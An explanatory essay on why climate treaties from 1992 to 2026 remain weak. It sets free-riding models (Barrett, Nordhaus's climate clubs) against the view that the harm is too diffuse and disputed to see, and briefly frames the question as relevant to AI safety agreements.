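# Why climate treaties are weak: free-riding or hard-to-see harm, and which problem AI safety resembles

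## The climate treaties and the two explanations for their weakness

Three treaties make up most of the international law on climate change: the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. Nearly every country has joined the first, and diplomats meet every year to negotiate the next steps. Greenhouse gas emissions have still risen for most of the time since 1992. Few of the treaties' duties would make a government burn less coal, oil or gas than it otherwise would, and a government that neglects those duties or withdraws faces very little penalty.

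People disagree about why governments settled for weak climate treaties. One explanation is that countries have little incentive to cut emissions, because each pays for its own cuts and shares the benefit with everyone else. Another is that the harm is hard to see because it is diffuse, slow and open to dispute. (A third is that, within each country, the industries and voters who would lose from a cut are in conflict with those who would gain.) If making artificial intelligence safe requires rival states and companies to agree on limits, it helps to know what stopped them from agreeing on emissions, and why they did so much better with the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

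### What the three treaties require

The Convention's goal is to keep greenhouse gases below the level of "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (United Nations, 1992). Every member must publish an inventory of its emissions and draw up a national programme for dealing with them. Richer countries also had to adopt policies that limit emissions, and report on them, "with the aim of" returning to 1990 levels by the end of the 1990s. This target was not binding, so the United States broke no binding promise when its emissions kept rising through the decade. The rich countries also undertook to help pay for the efforts of poorer ones. Under Article 4, how much poorer countries do depends on whether that money arrives, and governments are still arguing about this funding.

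The Kyoto Protocol replaced the Convention's aim with numerical targets. According to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Text of the Kyoto Protocol*, it set binding targets for 37 industrialised countries and the European Community, averaging 5 per cent below 1990 emission levels over 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no targets. A country that exceeded its target would have to make up the excess plus 30 per cent in the next period, and could not sell emission permits in the meantime. But governments still had to negotiate the targets for that next period, and any member could leave on a year's notice. Canada, which was far above its target, gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later, before the penalty could apply. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so its target was never binding.

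Under the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, each government instead sets its own target, called a "nationally determined contribution" or pledge, and submits a new and more ambitious one every five years. It must take domestic measures aimed at meeting the pledge, but it has no duty to meet it. The binding duties are mostly procedural, such as submitting a pledge, counting emissions and letting experts review the figures. Article 15 requires the committee that oversees compliance to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". After three years as a member, a country may leave on one year's notice without giving a reason.

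The United States has now used that exit twice. It first gave notice on 4 November 2019, the first day the rules allowed it (United Nations, 2019), and rejoined in early 2021. It gave notice again on 27 January 2025, and that withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). A month later it gave notice that it was also leaving the 1992 Convention, effective 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026). *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (E&E News, 2026) called this step unprecedented. *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026) pointed out that only members of the Convention can join the Paris Agreement, so the effects may outlast the present administration. Neither treaty imposes a fine or a trade sanction on the United States for leaving.

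### Participation, depth and compliance

A climate treaty can be weak in participation (who joins), depth (how much members must do beyond what they would have done anyway), or compliance (whether they do it). A treaty can do well on one and badly on another. Governments can also trade one for another, for example by promising nothing difficult, which is the easiest way to get full compliance.

Almost every country has joined the Convention, but it requires very little of them. Members can meet most of their duties by filing reports, so compliance is hardly an issue.

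Kyoto's main weakness was limited participation by major emitters. The United States, then the largest emitter, stayed out, China, which was about to overtake it, had no target, and Canada withdrew. The countries that kept their targets met them, some by buying credits from others. However, Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken their emissions far below that, so the protocol required no cuts from them.

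The main problem with the Paris Agreement is depth, followed by compliance. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, observed that many countries need stronger policies to meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035, and that the countries on track have typically set targets much weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway. Counting kept pledges is therefore a poor measure of the agreement, because a government that promises less than it expects to achieve will look more faithful than one that promises a lot and falls a little short. About a third of countries had not submitted a new pledge in time for the UN's 2026 assessment, and they faced no consequences. The American exit has since added a participation problem.

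### Emissions, pledges and the 2026 conference

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with goals in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. The October 2026 summary, reprinted by the climate blog Desdemona Despair in *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 gigatons of CO2 equivalent, a unit that converts every greenhouse gas into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Emissions grew by about 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. Both rates are rounded averages, so compounding them backwards gives only a rough 1990 total of 35 gigatons. On that estimate, emissions in 2025 were something like 65 per cent higher than in 1990, the year that the Convention and Kyoto took as their baseline.

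Total emissions were slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024. UNEP declined to call this a peak because the uncertainty is much larger than the drop, and the drop came from land use and forests while fossil fuel emissions kept rising. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 gigatons, while 124 countries increased theirs by a combined 7.2 gigatons.

The pledges for 2035 fall well short of both temperature goals in the Paris Agreement, which are to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. UNEP no longer thinks the world can avoid passing 1.5°C. In the best path it still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and comes back down to 1.5°C by 2100.

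| Change in global emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if governments carry them out in full | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

The pledges lead to about 2.6°C of warming by 2100 and current policies to 2.8°C, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). A year earlier, the projection for the pledges was 2.3 to 2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). UNEP attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions. If every government did everything it has pledged, the world would be only 0.2°C cooler than under current policies, so the shortfall comes more from weak pledges than from governments failing to keep them.

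The latest attempt to raise the promises failed. COP31, the thirty-first conference of the Convention's members, ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026, two days late. The Turkish and Australian presidency had proposed an overall political statement, the "Antalya pact", with no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. Carbon Brief reported in *COP31* (2026) that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Accounts differ on who was to blame. European Parliament Research reported in *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) that a small group of countries had blocked any language on fossil fuels, and a larger group then refused a text without it. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blamed an EU threat to walk out and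 stressed that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its thin provisions on finance. In both accounts, the objectors could block an agreement because the conference decides by consensus, which lets a handful of governments stop all the others.

Governments still settled 36 agenda items, according to the presidency's count, reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the formal talks, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35 per cent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035. But Chatterjee and Kung's list of items carried over to the next session includes the two that bear most directly on depth, the work programme on cutting emissions and the guidance on what national pledges should contain.

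Calling this record a failure, as many do, goes a little too far, or at least leaves out what would have happened without the treaties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, for example, describes three decades in which leaders "failed to slow global temperature rise". But since 2015, emissions have grown at about half their earlier rate. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of Paris, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Renewables and policy kept emissions from growing even faster in 2024, according to PIK's *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections*, and more countries have passed their emissions peak.

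It is harder to say how much of this the treaties caused. UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering the projections and spurring renewables, according to *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025). But UNEP is not a neutral judge of UN diplomacy, and solar panels might have become cheap without Paris. The treaties probably helped, though nobody has established by how much, and the result still seems far from what their members said they wanted.

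### The concepts behind the dispute

The incentive explanation starts from public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. A street lamp in a private lane is a public good because it lights the way for every household, including those that paid nothing. Suppose the lamp costs 300 pounds and is worth 50 pounds to each of ten households. Together they would gain 200 pounds by buying it, but no household would buy it alone.

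Free-riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A flatmate who cooks in the kitchen every evening but never cleans it is free-riding. A stable climate is a public good, and the way to contribute to it is abatement, which means reducing emissions. A household that turns down its heating in winter is abating on a small scale, and it gives up some warmth to do so.

Economists often describe free-riding as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does best by not cooperating, whatever the others do, though all would be better off if they all cooperated. For example, two shop owners on the same street may both want Sundays off. If one shop closes, the other gains by opening and taking its customers. If one opens, the other must open too or lose trade. So both open every Sunday and share the customers they would have had in six days anyway. Promising to close does not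 help much, because each owner still gains by breaking the promise.

In a coordination game, by contrast, each party wants to cooperate as long as the others do. For example, two friends might each be willing to get up for a six o'clock run, but only if the other comes. A promise is nearly enough here, because neither friend has a reason to break it once they trust the other to come. How much enforcement a treaty needs therefore depends heavily on which of the two games it resembles.

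The perception explanation is that climate treaties are weak because the harm is hard to see. Harm is legible when people can see and agree on its existence, cause, size and victims, and illegible when they can't do so for one or more of these. If a child kicks a football through a neighbour's kitchen window, the harm is legible because the neighbour can see the broken glass, the ball and the child. Greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere and act over decades, so even someone who accepts the general science may not be able to say whose emissions damaged whose crops.

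### Two explanations and what would separate them

According to the incentive explanation, each country bears the full cost of cutting its emissions but receives only a small part of the benefit, so each does best to cut little and leave the rest to others. Governments therefore sign only treaties that require roughly what they would do anyway, and they withdraw from or ignore treaties that require more.

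According to the perception explanation, governments and voters would pay to prevent harm they could plainly see, but climate harm is too diffuse, delayed and disputed to move them. Governments sign weak treaties because they and their voters do not feel, or do not agree, that the danger justifies strong ones.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If incentives are the obstacle, behaviour should change when the payoffs do, for example through a cheap substitute for coal or a tariff on countries outside a treaty, even if beliefs about the harm stay the same. If perception is the obstacle, behaviour should change when the harm becomes easier to see, even if the costs stay the same.

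The two explanations overlap, because a government's beliefs about climate damage affect what it expects to gain from cutting emissions. A government that learns that warming will do twice the damage has more reason to cut under either explanation, but the two differ in how large a response they imply. For example, a cut might cost a country 10 and prevent 100 of damage worldwide, of which 2 would have fallen on the country itself. A government that counts only its own gains would refuse. If new evidence doubled the damage, the country's own share would rise to 4, which is still less than 10, and the government would still refuse. If a new technology instead lowered the cost from 10 to 1, the same government would make the cut without learning anything new about the climate.

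The treaties themselves offer weak evidence for the incentive explanation. In the 1992 preamble, governments noted "many uncertainties" about the timing, size and regional pattern of climate change. By 2015 they were writing of an "urgent threat". In between they tried binding targets, which they gave up at Paris. A firmer official view of the harm therefore did not bring firmer obligations, which is roughly what the incentive explanation predicts. But the wording of a preamble is a poor guide to what voters believe, and governments also had to give up binding targets to bring in countries that had refused them under Kyoto. The slowdown in emissions since 2015 doesn't settle which explanation is right either, because clean energy became cheaper while the science became harder to dispute.

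## The case that free-riding explains it: Barrett, Nordhaus and the arithmetic of treaties

In economists' simplest models of climate treaties, every government acts in its own interest and knows exactly how much harm emissions do, yet the resulting treaty is either small or weak. If those models are roughly right, climate treaties could have turned out as they have even if nobody had misjudged the danger.

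### When a country cuts emissions without a treaty

Suppose each of *N* identical countries can make one cut in its emissions at a cost of *c*. A cut is worth *b* to every country, wherever it takes place, and so *Nb* to the world.

If *c* is less than *b*, each country gains from its own cut even when no other country acts, so no treaty is needed. If *c* is more than *Nb*, the cut costs more than it is worth to the whole world, so no country should make it. If *c* is between *b* and *Nb*, all countries would be better off if they all made the cut, but each does best by not cutting, whatever the others do. This is a prisoners' dilemma with *N* players.

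A treaty can do some good in this middle range, because its members can decide together. When *k* countries act as one, a cut by any of them is worth *kb* to the group, so cutting pays once *kb* exceeds *c*. Suppose there are 100 countries, *b* is 1 and *c* is 9.5. Cutting then pays only if the treaty has at least ten members. If one of ten members left, the other nine would stop cutting, so the leaver would save 9.5 but lose 10. An eleventh country would lose by joining, because the ten are cutting anyway and it would pay 9.5 for an extra benefit of 1. A treaty that achieves anything here is therefore self-enforcing only with ten members, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences*, Kolstad (2014) gives the general rule that the treaty settles at the smallest membership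 for which cutting pays.

The table keeps 100 countries and a benefit of 1 each, and changes only the cost.

| Cost of a cut | Countries that cut | World's gain if all 100 cut | World's gain from the cuts that happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100, without a treaty | 9,910 | 9,910 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 9,050 | 905 |
| 49.5 | 50 | 5,050 | 2,525 |
| 97.5 | 98 | 250 | 245 |

There was hardly anything to gain from the treaty with 98 members, though its size would make it look like a diplomatic success. When full cooperation would be worth 9,050, the treaty has ten members and achieves a tenth of that gain.

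Cheaper technology can even make things worse. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon 2012) describes this effect in this kind of model. When the cost of cutting emissions falls from 49.5 to 9.5, the treaty shrinks from 50 members to 10 and the world's gain drops by almost two thirds. The gain recovers fully only when the cost falls below 1, because every country then cuts on its own. The result deserves some suspicion, since it depends on nine countries really abandoning their cuts as soon as a tenth leaves. But it does suggest that substitution, which means replacing a harmful product or process with another that does the same job, works best when the country adopting the substitute gains more than it spends, and that merely lowering the cost may not be enough.

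### Why at most three countries stay in

Constant costs are not very realistic. A country usually starts with its easiest cuts, and each further ton costs more than the last. Suppose instead that a country which abates *q* units pays *cq*²/2, so that the next unit always costs *cq*. If *Q* is the total abatement by all countries, each country's net gain is

*bQ* − *cq*²/2

A country outside the treaty abates until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that country alone. This point is *cq* = *b*, so the country abates *b*/*c*. Each of the *k* treaty members counts the benefit to all members, so it abates until *cq* = *kb*, which gives *kb*/*c*. If all *N* countries joined, each would abate *Nb*/*c*, or *N* times as much as it would alone.

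Now take a member that is thinking of leaving. It would reduce its abatement from *kb*/*c* to *b*/*c*, which saves it (*k*² − 1)*b*²/2*c*. Against this, there would be less abatement to enjoy. The leaver itself abates (*k* − 1)*b*/*c* less, and each of the *k* − 1 remaining members, with one country fewer to care about, abates *b*/*c* less. Total abatement therefore falls by 2(*k* − 1)*b*/*c*, which costs the leaver 2(*k* − 1)*b*²/*c*. It has no reason to go if this loss is at least as large as the saving:

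2(*k* − 1) ≥ (*k*² − 1)/2

This rearranges to *k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0, which is true only when *k* is between 1 and 3, so at most three countries stay in. The saving from leaving grows with the square of the membership, while the loss grows only in proportion to it, so the saving exceeds the loss once there are four members.

With 100 countries and *b* = *c* = 1, the numbers look like this:

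| Members | Total abatement | Net gain of each member | Net gain of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – |
| 3 | 106 | 101.5 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 112 | 104 | 105.5 |
| 10 | 190 | 140 | 171.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,801.5 |

The three-country treaty raises total abatement from 100 to 106, whereas full cooperation would raise it to 10,000. But if all 100 countries joined a treaty, any one of them could nearly double its net gain by leaving.

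A treaty with few members achieves less when more countries share the problem. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a version of the model with ten countries, in which three members raise total net benefits from 38,000 to 57,200 out of a possible 200,000, or about 12 per cent of the available improvement. With 100 countries, three members achieve about 0.1 per cent of it.

The condition for staying in the treaty does not depend on *b*, *c* or *N*. This matters to the dispute with the perception explanation because, in this model, seeing the harm more clearly makes each country abate more without making cooperation any easier. If new evidence convinced every government that climate damage was twice as bad, *b* would double, and so would abatement, to 200 with no treaty, 212 with a treaty of three and 20,000 with full cooperation. The treaty would still have three members,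 and abatement would fall short of full cooperation by the same proportion.

### Barrett: the problem is keeping countries in

Much of this theory goes back to *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), in which the economist Scott Barrett built two models of treaties that no third party can enforce. In both, treaties do little when many countries share the resource.

The limit of three is a special case in that work, because it assumes that a unit of abatement is worth the same however much other countries have already done. Barrett also looked at what happens when each further unit is worth less than the one before and the treaty's members choose their abatement before outsiders do. Outsiders then do less as the members do more, which undoes part of the treaty's effect. Barrett could solve little of this version with algebra and used simulations instead, as Kolstad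 explains. In this version, treaties could have many members, but only when cooperation had little to add, either because countries would have done most of the abatement alone or because abatement was hardly worth doing. The FAO attributes this to the fact that when many countries share a problem, one departure barely hurts the others, so they have little cause to respond and the country that leaves has little to fear.

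Almost every country has joined the climate Convention, which seems hard to reconcile with a treaty of three. But countries can also free-ride inside a treaty, as Barrett (2000) pointed out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. In what he called a consensus treaty, every country joins but does too little, because a treaty that demanded more could not keep them all in.

*On International Cooperation*, Bård Harstad's (2024) survey of this theory, describes a similar trade-off between depth and participation. Harstad considers members that give each other's benefits less weight than their own, as one might expect of governments that write their own pledges. In the 100-country example, his formula implies that all 100 would stay in a treaty if each gave another member's benefit about 2 per cent of the weight it gave its own. Each country would then abate three units instead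 of one. The total of 300 would be much higher than the 106 from a deep treaty of three countries, but only 3 per cent of what full cooperation would achieve. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) also finds that treaties can be large, and can grow over time, if members cooperate only in part. The Paris Agreement looks much like this, with near-universal membership and modest cuts, so its many signatures are only weak evidence against the free-riding explanation.

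Barrett also thought that people worried about compliance when the harder problem was participation. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes had argued that states mostly keep their treaties out of respect for international law rather than fear of sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that states keep their treaties because the treaties require so little. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) tested how much compliance matters by assuming that every member always keeps its word. This assumption made no difference when the cost of cutting emissions did not depend on how many other countries were cutting theirs. The worst thing a member can do to the others is to behave as if it had left, so a threat strong enough to keep it in is also strong enough to make it comply, but a believable threat of that strength is hard to find.

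Canada's exit from Kyoto fits this view quite well, because leaving let it avoid the penalty for missing its target. Barrett had complained a decade earlier that Kyoto's negotiators spent their effort on targets and timetables when they should have started by asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

### Nordhaus: a club with a tariff

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2018, reached much the same diagnosis and proposed a remedy. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, he accepted that slow progress on climate policy has several causes, including a poorly informed public, difficult science, industry lobbying and the delay between costs and benefits, but he called free-riding the fundamental reason.

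Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimated how far free-riding lowers carbon prices. He started from the social cost of carbon, the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. A country acting in its own interest will charge its polluters only for the damage that falls at home. If damage is proportional to the size of the economy, a country with a tenth of world output will set its carbon price at a tenth of the efficient level. Averaging across real economies, Nordhaus got a world carbon price of about 12 per cent of the efficient one. That is higher than the 1 per cent that 100 equal countries reach without a treaty, because large economies such as the United States and China bear a larger share of the damage from their own emissions. He also described free-riding over time, in which people alive now enjoy the benefits of burning fossil fuels and leave the damage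 to later generations. His *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (Foreign Affairs, 2020) applies the diagnosis to both Kyoto and Paris, on the grounds that both treaties are voluntary.

Nordhaus's remedy is a club. Members agree on a minimum carbon price, say 25 dollars a ton, which each can reach with a tax or tradable permits. They also put a tariff of a few per cent on everything they import from non-members. Nordhaus considered taxing imports according to the emissions from making them, which is closer to the carbon border charges that some governments have adopted. He rejected this because it would be complicated and would miss most of the problem. The United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations. The uniform tariff is meant to make countries join, so it doesn't need to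 reflect the carbon in each product.

Barrett had warned that trade sanctions often hurt the countries that impose them, which makes the threat hard to believe. Nordhaus answers that a small tariff usually benefits the importing country at the exporter's expense, so members would want to impose it.

#### The simulations

Nordhaus tested the idea with a model of 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India, using data for 2011. Each region chose whatever gave it the highest income after climate damage, abatement costs and tariffs. He combined four carbon prices, each equal to an assumed social cost of carbon, with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 per cent, which made 44 versions of the club. For each version, the computer started with some set of members and then picked regions at random, alone or in groups, to join or leave. It kept a change if every region that switched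 was better off, and stopped when it could find no more such changes.

For example, if all the other rich countries had joined a club with a price of 25 dollars and no tariff, the United States would lose 8.2 billion dollars a year by joining, because its extra abatement would cost more than the damage it avoided at home. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would gain 44.1 billion. The whole difference comes from trade, because joining would spare it a 15.6 billion loss from other countries' tariffs and bring it a 36.7 billion gain from its own tariffs on the countries still outside.

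| Carbon price (dollars per ton) | Emissions cut if all regions join | What happened as the tariff rose |
|---|---|---|
| 12.50 | 9% | All regions joined at about 2% |
| 25 | 18% | Six regions stayed out at 1%; nearly all the possible gain at 2 to 3% |
| 50 | 36% | About three members at 2%; over 90% of the possible gain at 5% |
| 100 | 72% | About four members at 9%; some regions stayed out even at 10% |

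With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. A modest tariff was enough to support a modest carbon price, but the club failed at the highest carbon prices. A higher carbon price increases what a country saves by staying out, while the tariff costs it the same. A club with few members is also a small market, so its tariff does little damage to countries outside it. At a mid-range tariff, the average carbon price across the world was lower when the club aimed for 100 dollars than when it aimed for 50.

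Some regions also joined more readily than others. Canada was a member in 88 per cent of the versions with a tariff and the EU in 83 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for China, 53 per cent for India and 45 per cent for South Africa. The regions that joined most readily tended to trade a lot, produce little carbon for each dollar of output, or expect heavy climate damage.

Nordhaus then started the model with Kyoto's original members and no tariff. The treaty collapsed every time, and he concluded that Kyoto "was doomed from the start". That seems too strong, because he had assumed that governments pursue only their national income, leaving out ideology, short-sightedness and party politics. Under that assumption, a treaty that costs each member more than it gains will always collapse. The simulation shows that free-riding would have been enough to make Kyoto fail, but not that it was the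 actual cause.

The club also depends on non-members not retaliating against its tariff. Nordhaus's model leaves out retaliation, and he wanted governments to rewrite trade law to forbid it, though he admitted that the danger to the trading system was serious. A large club might avoid retaliation, but a club of three or four countries would probably face tariffs in return, and a club has to start with a few members.

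#### Later work on clubs

The 2015 model covered a single period, so it did not show whether a club could survive as the carbon price rises over decades. Nordhaus addressed this question with multi-period models in *Climate Club Futures* and *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021).

Other economists have asked whether payments could replace tariffs. Dutta and Mateen (2025) found that a club without payments has at most three members, the same limit as before. If members can pay outsiders to join, the club grows to half of all countries. If outsiders can pay as well, one possible result is that every country joins and emissions fall to the best level for the world. When countries decide on their payments in turn, this is the only result.

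Nordhaus had ruled payments out, except for some leniency towards poor countries, because he expected payments to make a club unstable. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the terms, two of them can vote themselves 110 each and leave the third with 80. A different pair can then do the same. Barrett was doubtful because rich countries have to find the money and each would prefer that the others paid, so the free-riding moves from cutting emissions to paying for the cuts. Dutta and Mateen's result is encouraging, but it shows only what self-interested countries could do under certain bargaining rules. Governments' long quarrel over climate finance suggests that doing it would not be easy in practice.

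### Which objections make room for larger treaties

Other economists have attacked the small-treaty result by changing its assumptions, and several of these changes do allow larger treaties.

The derivation above treats abatement as a single decision, but governments deal with each other year after year. In Harstad's simplest repeated game, any violation ends cooperation for good, so a country that cheats gains in one period but loses in every later one. All 100 countries could then keep to the best cuts if each values the next period at least half as much as the present one. If the others might not notice a violation, or would forgive it after a while, countries may have to settle for smaller cuts.

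Barrett doubts that anyone would carry out this threat. After one country cheated, the other 99 would all do better by forgiving it and starting again, and the cheat would know that. He therefore allowed only punishments that the punishing countries would have no reason to call off. In his model with constant costs, large groups of countries can again sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. If a cut costs 149 times what it is worth to one country, as many as 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but they gain next to nothing. If a cut costs only a third more than it is worth to one country, no more than two can sustain it. However, Kolstad cites later work by Asheim and Holtsmark in which sufficiently patient countries sustain full cooperation even though they are free to renegotiate. Repeated play can therefore enlarge a treaty, but how much depends on which punishments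 one finds believable.

Treaties can also be larger if countries foresee how others will respond when they leave. In the 100-country example, a treaty of five gives each member 107.5. A member that expected the other four to stay would leave, because it would then get 111.5 as an outsider. But a treaty of four is unstable, so a second country would leave, and the first would end up with only 105.5. A country that foresees this stays in. Harstad reports that, by this reasoning, treaties can have 3, 5, 8, 13 or 20 members. The argument assumes that a country cannot leave and return later, but the United States did so when it rejoined the Paris Agreement in 2021.

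Countries invest less in green technology when new climate talks are coming soon. A country that has already built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so its partners will ask more of it at the next negotiation. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It raises emissions, but it can also encourage countries to join a treaty. If an expected member stays away from the talks, the others may sign only a short treaty while they wait for it to return, and they will invest little in the meantime. The absent country suffers from the extra emissions too, so it has more reason to join in the first place. Once everyone has joined, the members sign a long treaty and the hold-up problem goes away.

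This can make treaties much larger, though not reliably. If countries value the next period at 90 per cent of this one, Harstad's formulas give a largest treaty of 21 members when clean technology and lower energy use become more expensive at the same rate. If technology becomes expensive twice as fast, the largest treaty has four. A long commitment does not help by itself, because the threat of a short one keeps members in. If the treaty covers investment as well as emissions, the hold-up problem disappears and the largest treaty again has three members. In his lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad concludes that leaving green investment out of Kyoto was not necessarily a mistake, and advises governments not to announce how long a treaty will last until they know who has joined.

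Differences between countries mostly make large treaties harder to form. According to Harstad's survey, treaties often get smaller when some countries care about the problem more than others. Payments between countries can make up for this, and very unequal countries may be unable to form a large treaty without them. In some models, however, payments lead to higher emissions. Differences in size alone may matter less. Kolstad found that a country's size did not affect its incentive to join, although a treaty among large countries achieves more.

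The limit of three also depends on how costs rise. Karp and Simon proved that it holds whenever the cost of the next unit of abatement rises at a steady or increasing rate. If that cost rises and then levels off, a treaty can have any number of members, even when there is a lot to gain. A new member then leads the others to cut much more, because the cost of further cuts is no longer rising much. Costs could plausibly follow this pattern in a country that replaces coal first with gas and then with solar power, so the limit of three looks like a result of assumptions chosen to simplify the algebra. Countries still have an incentive to free-ride, but it need not keep every treaty tiny.

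Self-interest may also be the wrong starting point. Kolstad describes a laboratory prisoners' dilemma, run by Charness and colleagues, in which a player who defected against a cooperator earned 7 and two defectors earned 2 each. A purely selfish player would always defect, but 15 per cent of players cooperated when mutual cooperation paid 4 each, 45 per cent when it paid 5, and 70 per cent when it paid 6. The players knew all the payoffs, so hidden or disputed harm cannot explain why most of them defected at 4. This and their strong response to the changing payoffs support the incentive explanation. But at 6 most of them cooperated even though defecting still paid more, which Barrett's and Nordhaus's models do not account for. Governments may or may not behave like people in a laboratory. When Kolstad gave the countries in his own model some concern for fairness and the common good, they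 became more willing to cut emissions on their own, but the stable treaties got smaller.

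## The case that climate harm is too diffuse and disputed to bind states

In Barrett's and Nordhaus's models, every government knows how much emissions will harm it. Real governments had to rely on disputed forecasts, and then ask voters to pay to prevent harm that few of them had noticed. According to the perception explanation, governments would have signed stronger treaties if the harm had been clearer.

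People accept large sacrifices when they can see a danger. In the spring of 2020, governments closed schools and much of their economies within weeks because of a new virus. Hospitals were filling up, doctors could identify the cause and count the dead, and anyone might catch it. Climate change has rarely seemed as visible, as easy to blame for specific harms, or as personally threatening to the people who would have to pay to stop it.

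### Five ways in which harm can be hard to see

It can be hard to tell whether a harm exists, what causes it, how large it is, whom it affects or when it will occur. All five are easy to tell when a water main bursts. Climate change was hard to assess in all these ways in 1990, but it has become easier since. The scores below are rough.

| | 1990 | 2005 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the harm exist? | Slight warming, perhaps natural | Clear warming, some dispute over the measurements | Settled |
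| What causes it? | Open | Probably greenhouse gases | Settled for warming overall, estimates for many single disasters |
| How large is it? | Very uncertain | Very uncertain | Less uncertain for temperature, still very uncertain for damage |
| Who suffers? | Mostly guesswork | Rough regional picture | Better regional picture, with gaps in poor countries |
| When does it strike? | Decades ahead | Mostly decades ahead | Already under way, with more to come |

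In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's panel of climate scientists, estimated that the world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous century. Natural variation could have caused that much warming, and the panel did not expect unequivocal proof of a human effect for at least a decade. By 2001 it thought that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming. In *Global Warming*, Keller (2003) counted only a few remaining controversies, but they concerned basic questions, such as whether heat from cities had distorted the temperature record and whether the sun was the main cause of warming. In 2021 the panel called human influence "unequivocal".

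Scientists took longer to connect climate change with particular disasters. They published the first such study in 2004, on the 2003 European heatwave, and concluded that human influence had very likely at least doubled the risk of such a hot summer. Researchers can now produce similar estimates within days. But Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025) note in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* that these studies mostly cover rich countries, although poorer ones suffer more. The people who suffer most therefore often have the least evidence about whether climate change contributed.

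The size of the harm is still hard to estimate. In 1990 the IPCC predicted about 1°C of further warming by 2025, with a range of 0.7 to 1.5°C, according to *Keeping it simple*, a 2015 paper by climate sceptics. The actual rise fell within that range, towards the lower end. *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed…* (Carvalho, Rafael and colleagues, 2022) found that later models, if anything, predicted slightly too little warming. For the end of this century, though, the IPCC's range under very high emissions still runs from 3.3 to 5.7°C. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* (2024) narrows it to between 4.1 and 5.8°C. Economists are even less certain how much damage a given amount of warming would do. The highest damage estimate in Nordhaus's club simulations was eight times the lowest.

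Governments gave up binding targets even as the harm became clearer, which counts against the view that climate treaties are weak because the harm is hard to see. The best reply is that agreement among scientists is a poor measure of what voters and politicians perceive, and that a danger can be well established without worrying many people.

### Why a known danger may not worry people

The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) argued in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* that people protect themselves when they feel worried, and that personal experience worries them more than statistics do. In one of Weber's experiments, people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in the first deck paid 9 dollars, while 90 per cent of the cards in the second paid 10 dollars and the rest paid nothing, so both decks paid the same on average. Of the people who saw a chart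 of the odds, 72 per cent chose the sure 9 dollars, compared with only 24 per cent of those who learned about the decks by drawing as many cards as they liked.

People who learn the odds by drawing cards give most weight to their latest draws, which seldom include the rare bad card. When it does come up, they overreact for a while. Serious climate damage has been similarly rare for most people in rich countries. Weber (2010), in *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, added that a slow shift in average conditions is hard to detect from personal experience.

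In the card experiment, the people who saw the odds were the more cautious group, so it doesn't fully explain why climate statistics leave people calm. Weber argues that a hazard also has to inspire dread. Nuclear accidents do, because they are catastrophic and nobody exposed to them feels in control. But gradual warming seems familiar, and people imagine they could always move somewhere cooler.

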